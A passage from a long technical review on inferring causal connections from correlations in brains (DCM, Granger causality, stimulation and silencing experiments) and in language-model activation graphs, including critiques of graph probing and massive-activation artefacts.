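$$\frac{ds}{dt} = z - \kappa s - \gamma(f-1), \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = s$$

where *f* is blood flow relative to its resting level and *s* is a signal that widens the vessels. Activity raises *s*, which raises *f*, while κ and γ control how quickly both return to normal. Further equations convert flow into blood volume and oxygen content, and then into the fMRI signal. Because DCM estimates these constants separately for each region, a slow blood response need not look like late neural activity. In the rats' touch cortex, David and colleagues estimated γ at 0.04, a third of its value in the thalamus. With that value and the estimated κ, flow returns to normal with a time constant of about 23 seconds.

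The next step is to compare candidate models. For each model *m*, the researcher calculates the evidence, which is the probability of the data *D* averaged over all the values that the model's parameters θ might have had beforehand:

$$p(D \mid m) = \int p(D \mid \theta, m)\,p(\theta \mid m)\,d\theta$$

A model with many free parameters can fit almost anything, but most of its possible parameter values fit badly, which lowers the overall probability of the data under the model. That probability is an integral over all the parameter values and is usually too hard to compute exactly, so DCM approximates its logarithm. By convention, a difference of three between two models' logarithms counts as strong evidence for the better model, since it means that the data are about 20 times as probable under that model.

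David and colleagues compared models with different regions as the driver. In two of the six rats, the best single model had the striatum as the driver, though in one of them the margin was insignificant. But the touch cortex was the best-supported driver in the group as a whole, and in every rat once the researchers pooled the models for each driver. DCM therefore identified the right driver from fMRI alone, as electrode recordings confirmed.

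### The objections to comparing models

In 2012, Gabriele Lohmann and colleagues criticised DCM for the number of possible models, the procedure for choosing among them, and the difficulty of validating the chosen one. The number of models grows extremely fast with the number of regions. Three regions have six possible directed connections, each present or absent, which gives 64 combinations. Five regions give about a million and ten give about 10²⁷, not counting the choices of where to put the entries of *B* and *C*. Researchers can test only a tiny share of these models, and the best one they test may be wrong.

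Friston and two colleagues published a reply in 2013, and Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues answered the commentaries in *Response to commentaries on our paper* (2013). The usual defence of DCM is that researchers should start with a few hypotheses that have independent support, rather than search all possible models. The model evidence then balances fit against complexity. Barnett and colleagues similarly describe DCM as a way to choose from "a limited repertoire of tightly-framed hypotheses", and consider it unsuited to exploration.

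This is a good answer to the first objection, but it makes the others more important. A comparison of models always produces a winner, even if every candidate is wrong. David and colleagues included the touch cortex because earlier electrode recordings had shown that the seizures began there. If the true driver had been outside their three regions, DCM would still have ranked the models, and the ranking would not have revealed the omission. Researchers can check whether the winning model fits the data well, but a model with the wrong wiring can also fit well.

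Defenders of dynamic causal modelling and Granger causality have criticised each other. But in *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality*, Friston (2011) apologised for an earlier "superficial and dismissive treatment" of Granger causality and said he did not want to conclude that fMRI researchers should not use it.

### Tests on simulated brains

The most influential test of these and other methods is the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, which Stephen Smith and colleagues at Oxford published in 2011. They ran 28 simulations, each with 50 virtual people, to generate artificial fMRI data from networks whose connections they had chosen. According to *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity*, the first four simulations had 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions and no confounders. Others added problems such as badly drawn regions.

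Several methods, including partial correlation and Bayes nets, were good at detecting whether two regions were connected, but finding the direction of the connection was much harder. Methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, performed very poorly. Patel's tau did reasonably well at direction. It compares how often *y* is active when *x* is active with how often *x* is active when *y* is active, and ignores the order of events. Of the added problems, drawing the regions wrongly did the most harm, which suggests that many studies go wrong before they choose a method.

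Patel's tau did not repeat its success in later tests. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* applied it to Smith's simulation with 50 regions. Patel's tau scored 0.55 for recovering the network, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the paper's new method scored 0.95. A large-scale version of DCM took too long to run on the same data. The developers of the new method ran this comparison, so its high score needs independent confirmation.

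The rat recordings are a more serious challenge to the 2011 ranking. *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* describes a reanalysis in which Patel's tau identified direction no better than chance, with or without deconvolution. DCM, and Granger causality after deconvolution, found the right direction in the group as a whole. Smith and colleagues had generated their data with a model based on DCM, and a method can do well on simulated data because the simulation has features that real brains lack. But the rat recordings cover only three regions and one kind of activity, so they cannot settle the ranking either.

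Some methods recover direction from simulated fMRI fairly often. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* describes a method that uses relationships between regions at the same instant. When the timing of blood responses in connected regions differed by 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, the method detected the true direction in 72 to 77 percent of cases. Larger timing differences made it miss more connections but not reverse more of them.

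Finding connections also becomes harder in large networks. In *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data*, Schmittmann, Jahfari and colleagues (2015) simulated connected networks of about 2,000 nodes. When they estimated these networks from ordinary correlations, the results were split into separate pieces, with too many edges inside each. Partial correlations with a penalty that favours few edges were more accurate, but hubs remained a problem when there were few observations.

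Novelli and Lizier (2021), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, tested network inference on nearly ideal simulated data. Their networks had 100 to 200 nodes, each with its own independent noise, and they recorded every node at every step. For most of these simulations, transfer entropy is equivalent to Granger causality. When they took all the other nodes into account, the inferred network approached the true one as the recording grew longer. Longer recordings did not remove the false connections that appeared when they considered each pair separately, because indirectly connected nodes can still be statistically dependent, and more data makes that dependence easier to detect.

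The results were somewhat worse in a more realistic simulation of 76 regions of the macaque brain, with non-linear interactions and slower sampling. The method that analyzed all nodes together still performed best. Recording every node therefore helps a great deal, provided the method uses all the recordings at once.

### Strong feedback

Inferred connections can be biased even when every unit is recorded, if the units feed back on each other strongly and the inference method's model is inexact, as in Das and Fiete's tests. The Fiete Lab's announcement, *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), adds that the bias remains however much data a researcher collects. The lab's earlier notice, *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), states that the typical error is to infer too many connections.

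Feedback makes connections harder to infer because it makes a few patterns of activity dominate. In a linear network, a pattern that feeds back on itself with strength λ is amplified by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.1 when λ is 0.1 and 5.6 when λ is 0.82. All neurons that take part in an amplified pattern are correlated, whether or not they are connected. A method must then account for these large correlations to find small direct effects, so a slight error in its assumptions can produce a false connection.

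*A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) reports a related failure. When its simulation included a few "command" neurons that strongly drove the others, many neurons fired together. The activity then varied too little for the method to estimate even the weak connections correctly.

The problem probably affects real brains. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* fitted a network model to recorded neurons and could reproduce their covariances only when feedback was strong, at about 0.82 on a scale where the model becomes unstable at 1. Under ideal conditions, however, *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* recovered the connections of 1,000 simulated neurons with an error rate below 1 percent. Connections can therefore be recovered despite feedback, but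 success depends on conditions that a real recording may not meet.

Das and Fiete's proposed remedy is to push the circuit far from its usual state. This requires only a simple input that suppresses activity, which is much cruder than controlling each neuron separately.

Wakhloo and Mizera, whose method uses high-frequency correlations, offer the most promising recent alternative that works by observation alone. Their central formula is

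$$C_{ij} \approx V_{ij}\,C_{jj} + C_{ii}\,V_{ji}^{*}$$

where *C* holds the correlations at a given high frequency, *V*ᵢⱼ is the direct effect of neuron *j* on neuron *i*, and the star marks a complex conjugate, which here corresponds to reversing time. For a standard model neuron, the contribution of a direct connection shrinks about 32-fold when the frequency rises tenfold. The contributions of two-step routes and shared outside input shrink 1,000-fold.

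The formula doesn't require the researcher to know how each neuron turns its input into spikes, so it avoids one kind of mismatch that caused errors in the methods Das and Fiete tested. Wakhloo and Mizera plan to move from simulated neurons to real recordings.

### Direction in artificial networks

These estimation problems largely disappear in an artificial network whose weights are available. In a transformer, a layer can influence only later layers, so researchers don't have to infer direction from timing. The weights also give the exact strength of each connection.

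Applying Granger causality to a language model anyway, with tokens as time points, could easily give the wrong direction of influence. Suppose that one unit responds to the word "New" and another unit in the same layer responds to "York". Because "York" often follows "New" in English, the first unit's past will help to predict the second unit's activity across a large collection of texts, so *F* will be above zero. But while the model processes a fixed text, neither unit can influence the other, even from one token to the next, because each layer takes input only from earlier layers.

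Recurrent models are more like brains because they feed their state back into themselves. A unit in such a model can affect itself through other units, and strong feedback can make unconnected units correlate. But a researcher who has the weights can write out the loop one step at a time, so that each influence runs from an earlier step to a later one. An ordinary language model also forms a loop when it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. That loop is easy to follow because every token is visible.

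Closed models are harder to study because the company provides only their answers. Outsiders can change the prompt and observe the effect, but they cannot see the activations or weights. To work out the internal mechanism, they would have to propose candidates and compare their predictions, as in DCM, and very different mechanisms could produce the same answers. They have less internal data than neuroscientists, who can record some of the activity inside the brain.

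Model comparison can matter even when the weights are open, because researchers usually want an explanation much simpler than a list of billions of numbers. They may replace part of a network with a simpler model, or choose between several accounts of what a group of units computes. The simpler model can contain connections that the network lacks, as happened with Das and Fiete's circuits. The best of several accounts can still be wrong, which was Lohmann and colleagues' objection to DCM. But anyone with the weights can change the relevant activations and check whether the network responds as the account predicts.

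## Brain experiments that compare correlation with stimulation and silencing

Neuroscientists can also intervene on living brains, though far less precisely than AI researchers can on an artificial network. They can make single neurons fire with light, quieten a region with a drug, or scan patients before and after surgeons cut a bundle of nerve fibres. Several groups have compared the results with correlations in brain activity.

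### Every neuron in a worm's head

The most complete comparison comes from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 188 neurons in its head and whose wiring anatomists have already mapped. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated these neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They bred worms whose neurons react to light and contain a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron for up to half a second. From 113 worms, they obtained data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

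In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Of those responses, 11 percent were inhibitory, though the true share is probably higher because inhibition shows up only in a neuron that is already active. In many other pairs, the responses varied too much between trials to tell whether a signal passed.

Randi and colleagues call the 1,310 pairs "functionally connected", by which they mean effective connections, including indirect ones. In the linear model $x = Wx + e$, stimulating unit *j* adds to its disturbance $e_j$, and the response of unit *i* is given by the entry in row *i*, column *j* of $(I-W)^{-1}$. The experiment therefore measures the total effect along all routes, not the direct connection in *W*.

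The wiring diagram predicted these effects poorly. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, but many such pairs showed no response. Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole network from its anatomy, and the simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair. Its predictions remained poor even after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every known connection to fit the data.

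One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't wired to. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the laser activated it. In mutant worms that cannot release such chemicals normally, the three responses the researchers examined most closely shrank or vanished. So even a complete wiring diagram can omit a common way that neurons influence each other.

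Randi and colleagues also recorded spontaneous activity in worms without the light-sensitive protein and tried to predict which neurons' activity would be correlated. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the anatomical simulation did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best. So correlations in the worm do reflect how signals travel through its nervous system.

However, this test predicted correlations from causal effects, which is the easy direction, so its success doesn't mean that anyone could recover the effects from the correlations. The prediction also depended on which neurons the researchers activated in the simulation, and it improved markedly when they activated only six neurons, chosen because they gave the best match.

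The correlation between two neurons can change sign even when no connection changes. Suppose neuron A excites both B and C, while neuron D excites B and inhibits C. B and C correlate positively when A is the main source of activity and negatively when D is.

The researchers also immobilised the worms for the recordings, and the added genes made the worms sluggish. When free to move, they crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Signals may travel differently in a healthy, moving worm.

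### Single neurons in the visual cortex

A mouse's brain is too large for such a survey, but researchers can stimulate single neurons within a small patch of it. In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) did this in the primary visual cortex of ten awake mice watching moving stripes. They used light to make one excitatory neuron at a time fire about six extra spikes over a quarter of a second, and recorded the neurons around it. They stimulated 518 neurons and measured the effect in 153,689 pairs of stimulated and recorded neurons.

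They defined the influence of one neuron on another as the change in the second neuron's activity relative to control trials with the same stripes, divided by that activity's normal variation between trials. In the control trials, they aimed the laser at 295 spots with no light-sensitive cell. Although all the stimulated neurons were excitatory, their average influence was inhibitory, presumably because they also excited nearby inhibitory cells. On average, the stimulated neurons excited neurons less than 70 micrometres away and suppressed those somewhat further away, most strongly at about 110 micrometres.

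Many neurons in this area are tuned, meaning they respond most to particular stimuli, such as stripes at a certain angle. Similarly tuned neurons suppressed each other more than dissimilar neurons did, although earlier studies had found that similarly tuned excitatory neurons have stronger and more frequent direct connections, through which they excite each other. Both findings can be true. If a neuron excites its neighbour directly with a strength of 0.2, but also excites inhibitory cells that suppress the neighbour with a strength of 0.3, its total influence is −0.1.

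Whether correlation agreed with influence depended on which correlation Chettih and Harvey used.

| Correlation | What it compares | Relation to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Signal correlation | The responses that each neuron's tuning predicts | Higher correlation, more suppression |
| Noise correlation | What remains after subtracting those predicted responses | Higher correlation, more excitation, but only for nearby pairs |
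| Trace correlation | The activity as recorded | Excitatory for the most strongly correlated pairs, inhibitory for the rest |

The first row is a real case of a common cause hiding inhibition. The stripes drive both neurons, so the neurons' activity rises and falls together even though each tends to suppress the other. Noise correlation works like a partial correlation that controls for the stimulus, and at short range it pointed in the right direction. Chettih and Harvey suggest that at longer range it may reflect other shared inputs.

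The pairs with the strongest raw correlation excited each other, and the most strongly anticorrelated pairs showed the strongest suppression. Between those extremes, the raw correlation was misleading, because even pairs with a weak positive correlation had an inhibitory influence on average.

All these results are averages over thousands of pairs. One neuron's effect on another was only about 2 percent of the second neuron's normal variation between trials. Chettih and Harvey stimulated each neuron 150 to 200 times and estimate that they would have needed about 2,500 repeats for a single pair's signal to equal the noise. They could therefore say how influence varies with correlation in general, but not whether a particular edge in a correlation graph was right.

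The light may also have weakly activated cells next to the target. To limit this problem, Chettih and Harvey made only a sparse set of neurons sensitive to light and discarded pairs less than 25 micrometres apart. They also found that the tuning of neurons near the target could not explain the results. Stray light therefore seems unlikely to have produced the suppression between similar neurons.

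Larger experiments suggest that this suppression is not a general rule. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025), researchers stimulated more than 1,000 groups of similarly tuned neurons in the visual cortex of 15 mice. The same circuit could strengthen or suppress matching activity in the surrounding neurons, depending on the size of the group. If that is right, one neuron may have no single causal effect on another for their correlation to match, because the effect depends on what else is active.

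*Connectivity underlying motor cortex activity during goal-directed behavior* (2025), by Arseny Finkelstein and colleagues, covers more than 20 million pairs of excitatory neurons in the motor cortex of mice that reached for rewards with their tongues. Neurons with similar tuning tended to excite each other if they were less than 100 micrometres apart. The assumption that similar neurons excite each other would thus be right for nearby neurons in this area but wrong, on average, for the visual cortex. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, used computer models to study how neurons' influence on each other depends on the pattern of connections, and they argue that this helps to explain contradictory results from earlier experiments.

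### Silencing a region can raise its correlations

Rocchi, Canella and colleagues (2022), in *Increased fMRI connectivity upon chemogenetic inhibition of the mouse prefrontal cortex*, found that silencing this region increased its fMRI correlations with the regions it sends signals to. Researchers often interpret a weaker fMRI correlation as weaker communication between two regions, but if that were right, silencing should have lowered these correlations.

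They first reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex of 16 mice for weeks by making its neurons produce a potassium channel that inhibits firing. In these mice, the prefrontal cortex correlated more strongly with the thalamus and with regions at the back of the cortex than it did in 19 control mice. All of these regions receive dense connections from the prefrontal cortex. No region correlated less strongly with the prefrontal cortex than in the control mice.

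Because the brain might have adapted over those weeks, the researchers repeated the test with a faster method. They gave 15 other mice a receptor that quietens neurons when a certain drug reaches it, and compared them with 19 controls. The two groups had similar correlations before the drug was injected, and the increase appeared gradually afterwards. Exciting the prefrontal cortex had the opposite effect, lowering its correlations.

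Electrode recordings suggest that the drug mainly removed spikes that were out of step with slow rhythms of up to four cycles per second. The remaining spikes followed those rhythms more closely, which may explain why the region's activity rose and fell more in step with that of other regions.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the prefrontal signal is *s* + *l*, where *s* is a slow rhythm shared with other regions and *l* is local activity. A target region's signal is *s* + 0.2*l* + *m*, where *m* is the target's own activity. If *s*, *l* and *m* are independent and each has variance 1, the two regions correlate at 0.59. Removing *l* raises the correlation to 0.71, even though local prefrontal activity no longer influences the target.

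Rocchi and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The drug did not detectably change the blood response, blood pressure or blood gases. Removing the global signal left most of the effect in place, though it weakened the increase in the thalamus in the first group of mice.

The main doubt concerns anaesthesia, because the sedation the researchers used strengthens slow rhythms. They obtained a similar result with a second combination of anaesthetics, and they cite studies of awake people in which inhibiting the motor cortex with magnetic pulses raised the correlation between the two hemispheres. But they also cite an experiment on awake rats in which silencing part of the cingulate cortex lowered its correlations. They suggest the rats may have been highly aroused, which would favour faster rhythms and direct communication between regions. That is plausible, but there are no electrode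 recordings from the rats to confirm it.

Experiments on monkeys have also given conflicting results. According to *The neural basis of resting-state fMRI functional connectivity in fronto-limbic circuits* (2024), silencing the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, raised its correlations in two lightly anaesthetised macaques. In an earlier study cited by Rocchi and colleagues, silencing the amygdala by a similar method lowered its correlations with connected regions.

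So silencing a region can change its correlations in either direction. Several studies of patients have reported unexpectedly strong correlations after strokes and in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. The mouse results suggest that a damaged region might correlate more because it is doing less of its own work, although a natural interpretation is that the brain is compensating by communicating more.

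### Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres

Researchers can use surgery to test whether correlations depend on particular fibres. The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of fibres, and to a lesser extent through a smaller bundle, the anterior commissure. In a 2013 study, O'Reilly and colleagues scanned three rhesus monkeys before and after surgery to cut the corpus callosum. In two of the monkeys, the surgeons also cut the anterior commissure.

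Correlations between the hemispheres fell severely in those two monkeys. They fell much less in the third, which still had its anterior commissure. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* concludes that secondary routes can maintain these correlations. O'Reilly and colleagues also found that correlations between regions with intact connections became stronger. An edge in a correlation graph can therefore change even if the connection between its two regions is unchanged.

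The conclusion about the anterior commissure depends on a single monkey, and two human cases mentioned in *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* (Roland, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) seem to contradict it. A six-year-old boy lost most of the correlation between his hemispheres even though his surgeons had spared the anterior commissure. Another patient still had some of the correlation four decades after surgeons cut both the corpus callosum and the anterior commissure.

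In their own, much larger study, Roland and colleagues compared scans of 22 people with severe epilepsy, taken before and after surgery to stop seizures spreading between the hemispheres. The surgeons cut the whole corpus callosum in 16 patients and spared its rear part in the other six.

After the complete operation, correlations between matching points in the two hemispheres fell almost to zero in the parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that combine information from several senses. They fell less in the areas for vision, touch and movement, perhaps because these have strong connections to the thalamus. After the partial operation, correlations between the visual areas were nearly unchanged, as expected, because the fibres that join them run through the rear part.

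More surprisingly, correlations between the frontal lobes fell less after the partial operation, even though surgeons had cut the fibres between those lobes in both operations. Roland and colleagues infer that signals were running back within one hemisphere, across the surviving fibres and forward again in the other. The correlation was evidence that a physical route connected the frontal lobes, but not that the route was direct.

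A small remnant of the bundle may be enough to keep the hemispheres integrated. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) reports that adults with only about one centimetre of the bundle left, at the rear, kept widespread correlations between their hemispheres and showed no behavioural signs of a divided brain. Here the correlations were arguably a better guide than the anatomy to whether the two halves were working together, although they gave little information about which fibres remained.

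Timing complicates all such experiments because a brain can reorganise after damage. The review of primate studies describes two monkeys with damage to the prefrontal cortex on one side. Their frontal correlations were disrupted at first but close to normal eight weeks later. After similar damage to the second side, the disruption was permanent, which suggests that the second side had until then been helping to compensate. If the monkeys had been scanned only at eight weeks, the first injury would have appeared to have almost no effect.

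Roland and colleagues largely avoided this problem by scanning patients one day after surgery. They scanned three patients again two to seven years later and found no recovery, though two of the three were sedated for the later scan. But people born without a corpus callosum can have nearly normal correlations between their hemispheres, perhaps because their brains developed other routes early in life.

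### Where correlation is a good guide

Some of the best evidence for correlation comes from people with epilepsy who have electrodes in their brains so that doctors can find the source of their seizures. Doctors can send an electrical pulse through one electrode and record the response at the others. The review *Mapping the Epileptogenic Brain Using Low-Frequency Stimulation* (2025) reports that correlations at rest match these responses, but only modestly.

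How well correlation matches the responses to stimulation depends on the distance between electrodes. The review describes a study by Crocker and colleagues that compared the responses with several other measures of connectivity, including Granger causality and scans of the brain's fibre tracts. For electrodes less than 30 millimetres apart, correlation-type measures of resting activity agreed best with the responses, especially for rhythms at 10 to 20 cycles per second. Beyond 30 millimetres, the fibre tracts agreed better.

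Distance may explain part of the agreement at short range. Nearby sites tend to correlate more and to respond more strongly to each other's stimulation, so the two measures could agree even if correlation were otherwise unrelated to influence. The recordings also cover only sites where doctors placed electrodes, in patients who have seizures. They measure electrical activity directly, so the result may not hold for fMRI, whose signal is too slow to contain such rhythms.

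A correlation can thus be wrong about the sign of an influence as well as its size. The clearest example is the mouse visual cortex, where most correlations were close to zero, and pairs of neurons with a weak positive correlation suppressed each other on average. How often such errors occur depends on the brain area, the distance between the neurons and probably how alert the animal is. None of these experiments gives an error rate that a researcher could apply to single edges in another network.

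## Correlation graphs built from language models

Researchers could test a correlation graph of a language model far more thoroughly than one of a mouse's brain, but they have mostly used such graphs to make predictions. In the most ambitious example, graph probing, Zheng and colleagues use a model's correlation graph for a text to predict how well the model handled that text. They introduced graph probing in June 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

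### Predicting performance from a graph

They measure performance by perplexity. If a model gives each correct token *k* the probability $p_k$, based on the tokens before it, then its perplexity on a text of *t* tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

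For each model, Zheng and colleagues made about 10,000 graphs from passages of web text, trained probes on 80 percent of them and tested the probes on the rest. Some probes were linear, using a weighted sum of the correlations, and others were small neural networks. For comparison, they also trained both kinds of probe on activations instead of graphs. The table shows R², the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe predicted.

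| Model | Linear, activations | Linear, graph | Network, activations | Network, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

The graphs performed much better than the alternatives. Deleting the weakest 90 percent of the edges hardly changed accuracy, and R² stayed above 0.6 with only 1 percent left. Graphs from larger models, with up to 14 billion weights, worked about as well.

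A model's correlation graph can't contain more information than its activations, because every correlation is calculated from them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the graph's information is much richer, but it can only be richer than the summary of the activations that the other probes received. For the probes that predicted the dates of artworks and the locations of places, that summary was each unit's average. In GPT-2, this is 768 numbers per text, compared with about 295,000 distinct correlations. A fairer comparison would also give those probes each unit's variance and largest value.

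The rival predictor should also be given the length of the text. The passages ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and perplexity usually falls when a model has more context. Length also affects the graph, because correlations between unrelated units average about 0.05 in absolute value over 256 independent tokens but 0.025 over 1,024. A probe could therefore infer the length from the graph and use it to predict perplexity.

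In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind when they used the method to try to detect hallucinations, which are answers that the input doesn't support, in models that process both images and text. Predictions based on length alone were correct in 50 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the model, while predictions based on the graph were correct in 79 to 91 percent. So length does not explain that result. It might still explain part of the perplexity result, for which Zheng and colleagues report no such control.

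### Every edge reflects a common input

Zheng and colleagues describe their graphs as showing how neurons connect, whereas He and colleagues state more carefully that their graph is not a literal wiring diagram. Units in the same layer do not feed into each other, so every edge must come from something upstream, though what that is remains an open question.

One experiment suggests that much of the structure in these graphs comes from the text. Zheng and colleagues trained a program to recognise when graphs from two different models came from the same text. On new texts, it ranked the right match above a wrong one about 87 to 92 percent of the time, even for unrelated models such as GPT-2 and Pythia. The units of these models don't correspond to each other, so whatever their graphs have in common presumably comes from the text, though some of it may reflect only the text's length.

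Word frequency is another candidate. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) attributes some unusual units in older models to token frequency in the training text. Rare words are harder to predict, so a text full of them tends to have high perplexity. If some units track frequency, they will correlate more strongly with each other in texts that mix common and rare words, and a probe could use those edges to predict perplexity.

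To test this, researchers could compare texts of the same length with a similar mix of word frequencies. If R² stayed near 0.9, the graph would have to reflect something less obvious than length or word frequency. If it fell sharply, the probe would mostly have been measuring how hard the text was, which can be done without knowing how the model works.

### One token can create an edge

A few extreme values cause a more technical problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of activations can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These extreme values occurred in the same two units whatever the text, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they occurred only at the first token.

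Very large activations are also common in newer models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found them in 20 of 24 models by a standard criterion, under which an activation must exceed 100 and be over 1,000 times the median for its token. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Zheng and colleagues studied, the largest activation was 13,248.

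*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token is so often affected. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so the early layers treat it in much the same way in every text. This pushes its activations towards a particular direction, and one or two early steps of the network produce an enormous output in response. Almost any token has this effect when placed first, including 98.4 percent of all tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single unit in the input to the step that produces this output.

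The affected units jump together, in nearly fixed proportions. For a correlation graph, this is the equivalent of a head movement in the scanner. Suppose that two units are independent and have variance 1 over *n* tokens, except that both jump to *m* at the first token. Their correlation is then approximately

$$r \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2+n}$$

With *m* = 50 and 256 tokens, the correlation is 0.91, although the units are unrelated at the other 255 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, it is still 0.71. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor He and colleagues report a calculation like this, but it applies to the formula they use. Zheng and colleagues sum from the first token onwards and do not mention excluding any tokens.

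Units that jump less are affected too. Over 256 tokens, a unit that jumps to an enormous value and one that jumps only to 5 would correlate at 0.30, whereas two units that both jump to 5 would correlate at only 0.09. The units with the most extreme jumps therefore correlate most strongly with everything else, which makes them hubs.

The size of the jumps that ordinary units make matters a great deal, and there is a hint that they can be large. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues found that half of all units had an absolute value of at least 13.9 at the token with the peak, while only a tenth of the activations in their summary for that model exceeded 1.37. If both figures describe the same layer, a typical unit is more than ten times its usual size at that token, and that token alone would make two typical units correlate at roughly 0.5 or −0.5 over 256 tokens.

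The obvious control, which takes a few lines of code, is to recompute the graph without the first token and any others with massive activations. Brain researchers similarly delete images with too much head motion. A rank correlation would also help and takes just as little code. It replaces each value with its position in the order from lowest to highest, and would be only about 0.01 in the example with two jumps to 50.

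### Are the stable hubs an artefact?

The clearest structure Zheng and colleagues found in their graphs is a set of hubs that hardly changes from text to text. They averaged the graphs of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B over a large collection of texts and picked the 50 units with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text. They call this set a default network, after the one in the brain, and suggest that it is a fundamental organising principle of language models.

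Massive activations would produce much the same pattern. They occur in fixed units regardless of the input, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the affected token has highly consistent properties across inputs and layers. Massive activations also last through the middle layers and disappear near the end. He and colleagues found that their hubs were also most stable in the middle layers.

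But massive activations alone can't account for 40 hubs, because Sun, Chen and colleagues found only two affected units in each of the three models they describe most closely. The remaining hubs would have to have smaller jumps or correlate with many other units for a different reason, such as belonging to a large group with similar responses.

He and colleagues also found that hubs in their graphs recurred more consistently across inputs than units chosen for their high activation. This counts against the artefact, because if hubs were just the units with the largest activations, both lists should be about equally stable. However, this inference depends on how activation is measured. A unit with a large, constant activation would rank high on average activation but produce no edges, because the Pearson formula subtracts each unit's mean.

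In their second result, disabling hubs in Qwen2.5-VL-3B did the most damage in the first layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that massive activations first appear in the fourth layer of the related Qwen2.5-7B. So at least some of the important hubs probably don't come from massive activations.

Researchers could settle much of this by checking how many of the 40 hubs are still hubs without the first token. They could also study models that lack massive activations, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch. Changing how the network rescales its activations cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 without making the model worse at predicting text. If the same kind of stable hubs appeared in these models, they would need a different explanation.

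### Normalisation and the global signal

Language models also perform an operation that resembles global signal regression. Before each step, GPT-2 and Pythia apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the average across all units from each token's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. Like global signal regression, this subtraction pushes correlations downwards.

The effect is tiny, though, because a layer has many units. For *d* independent units with equal variance, subtracting the average changes every correlation from zero to −1/(*d* − 1), which is about −0.001 for GPT-2's 768 units.

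The effect could be larger if big groups of units rose and fell together, as in the example of two brain networks, but that doesn't seem to happen in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that in all seven models tested on a million tokens from Wikipedia, positive and negative activations nearly cancelled on average, so there was little to subtract. Qwen2.5 uses RMSNorm, a simpler version that skips the subtraction. In models like these, normalisation changes only the copy of the residual stream passed to the next step, not the stream itself.

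Dividing by the overall size of the activations matters more because it shrinks the extreme values, but it doesn't solve the problem of the first token. If two of 896 units dominate that token equally, each has a value of about 21 after RMSNorm, while activations at other tokens are typically around 1. By the formula above, the two units would still correlate at 0.64 over 256 tokens. Researchers can measure both effects directly by building graphs from the activations before and after normalisation.

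### The same model can have different graphs

The choice of nodes is a deeper problem. Brain researchers also get different graphs when they divide the brain differently, but their regions are at least physical places in the brain. A unit of the residual stream is one coordinate in a list of numbers, and researchers can change the coordinates without changing what the model does.

To store models in less memory, *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the residual stream by a rotation matrix *Q*, which mixes the units but preserves the overall size of the activations. It undoes the rotation in the weights that read from the stream and applies it in the weights that write to it. The model's output stays the same, but no unit has much larger activations than the others any more.

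Rotating the residual stream works directly with RMSNorm. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that layer normalisation does not permit every rotation, because subtracting the average treats one direction differently from the rest. GPT-2 and Pythia use layer normalisation, so one first has to move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

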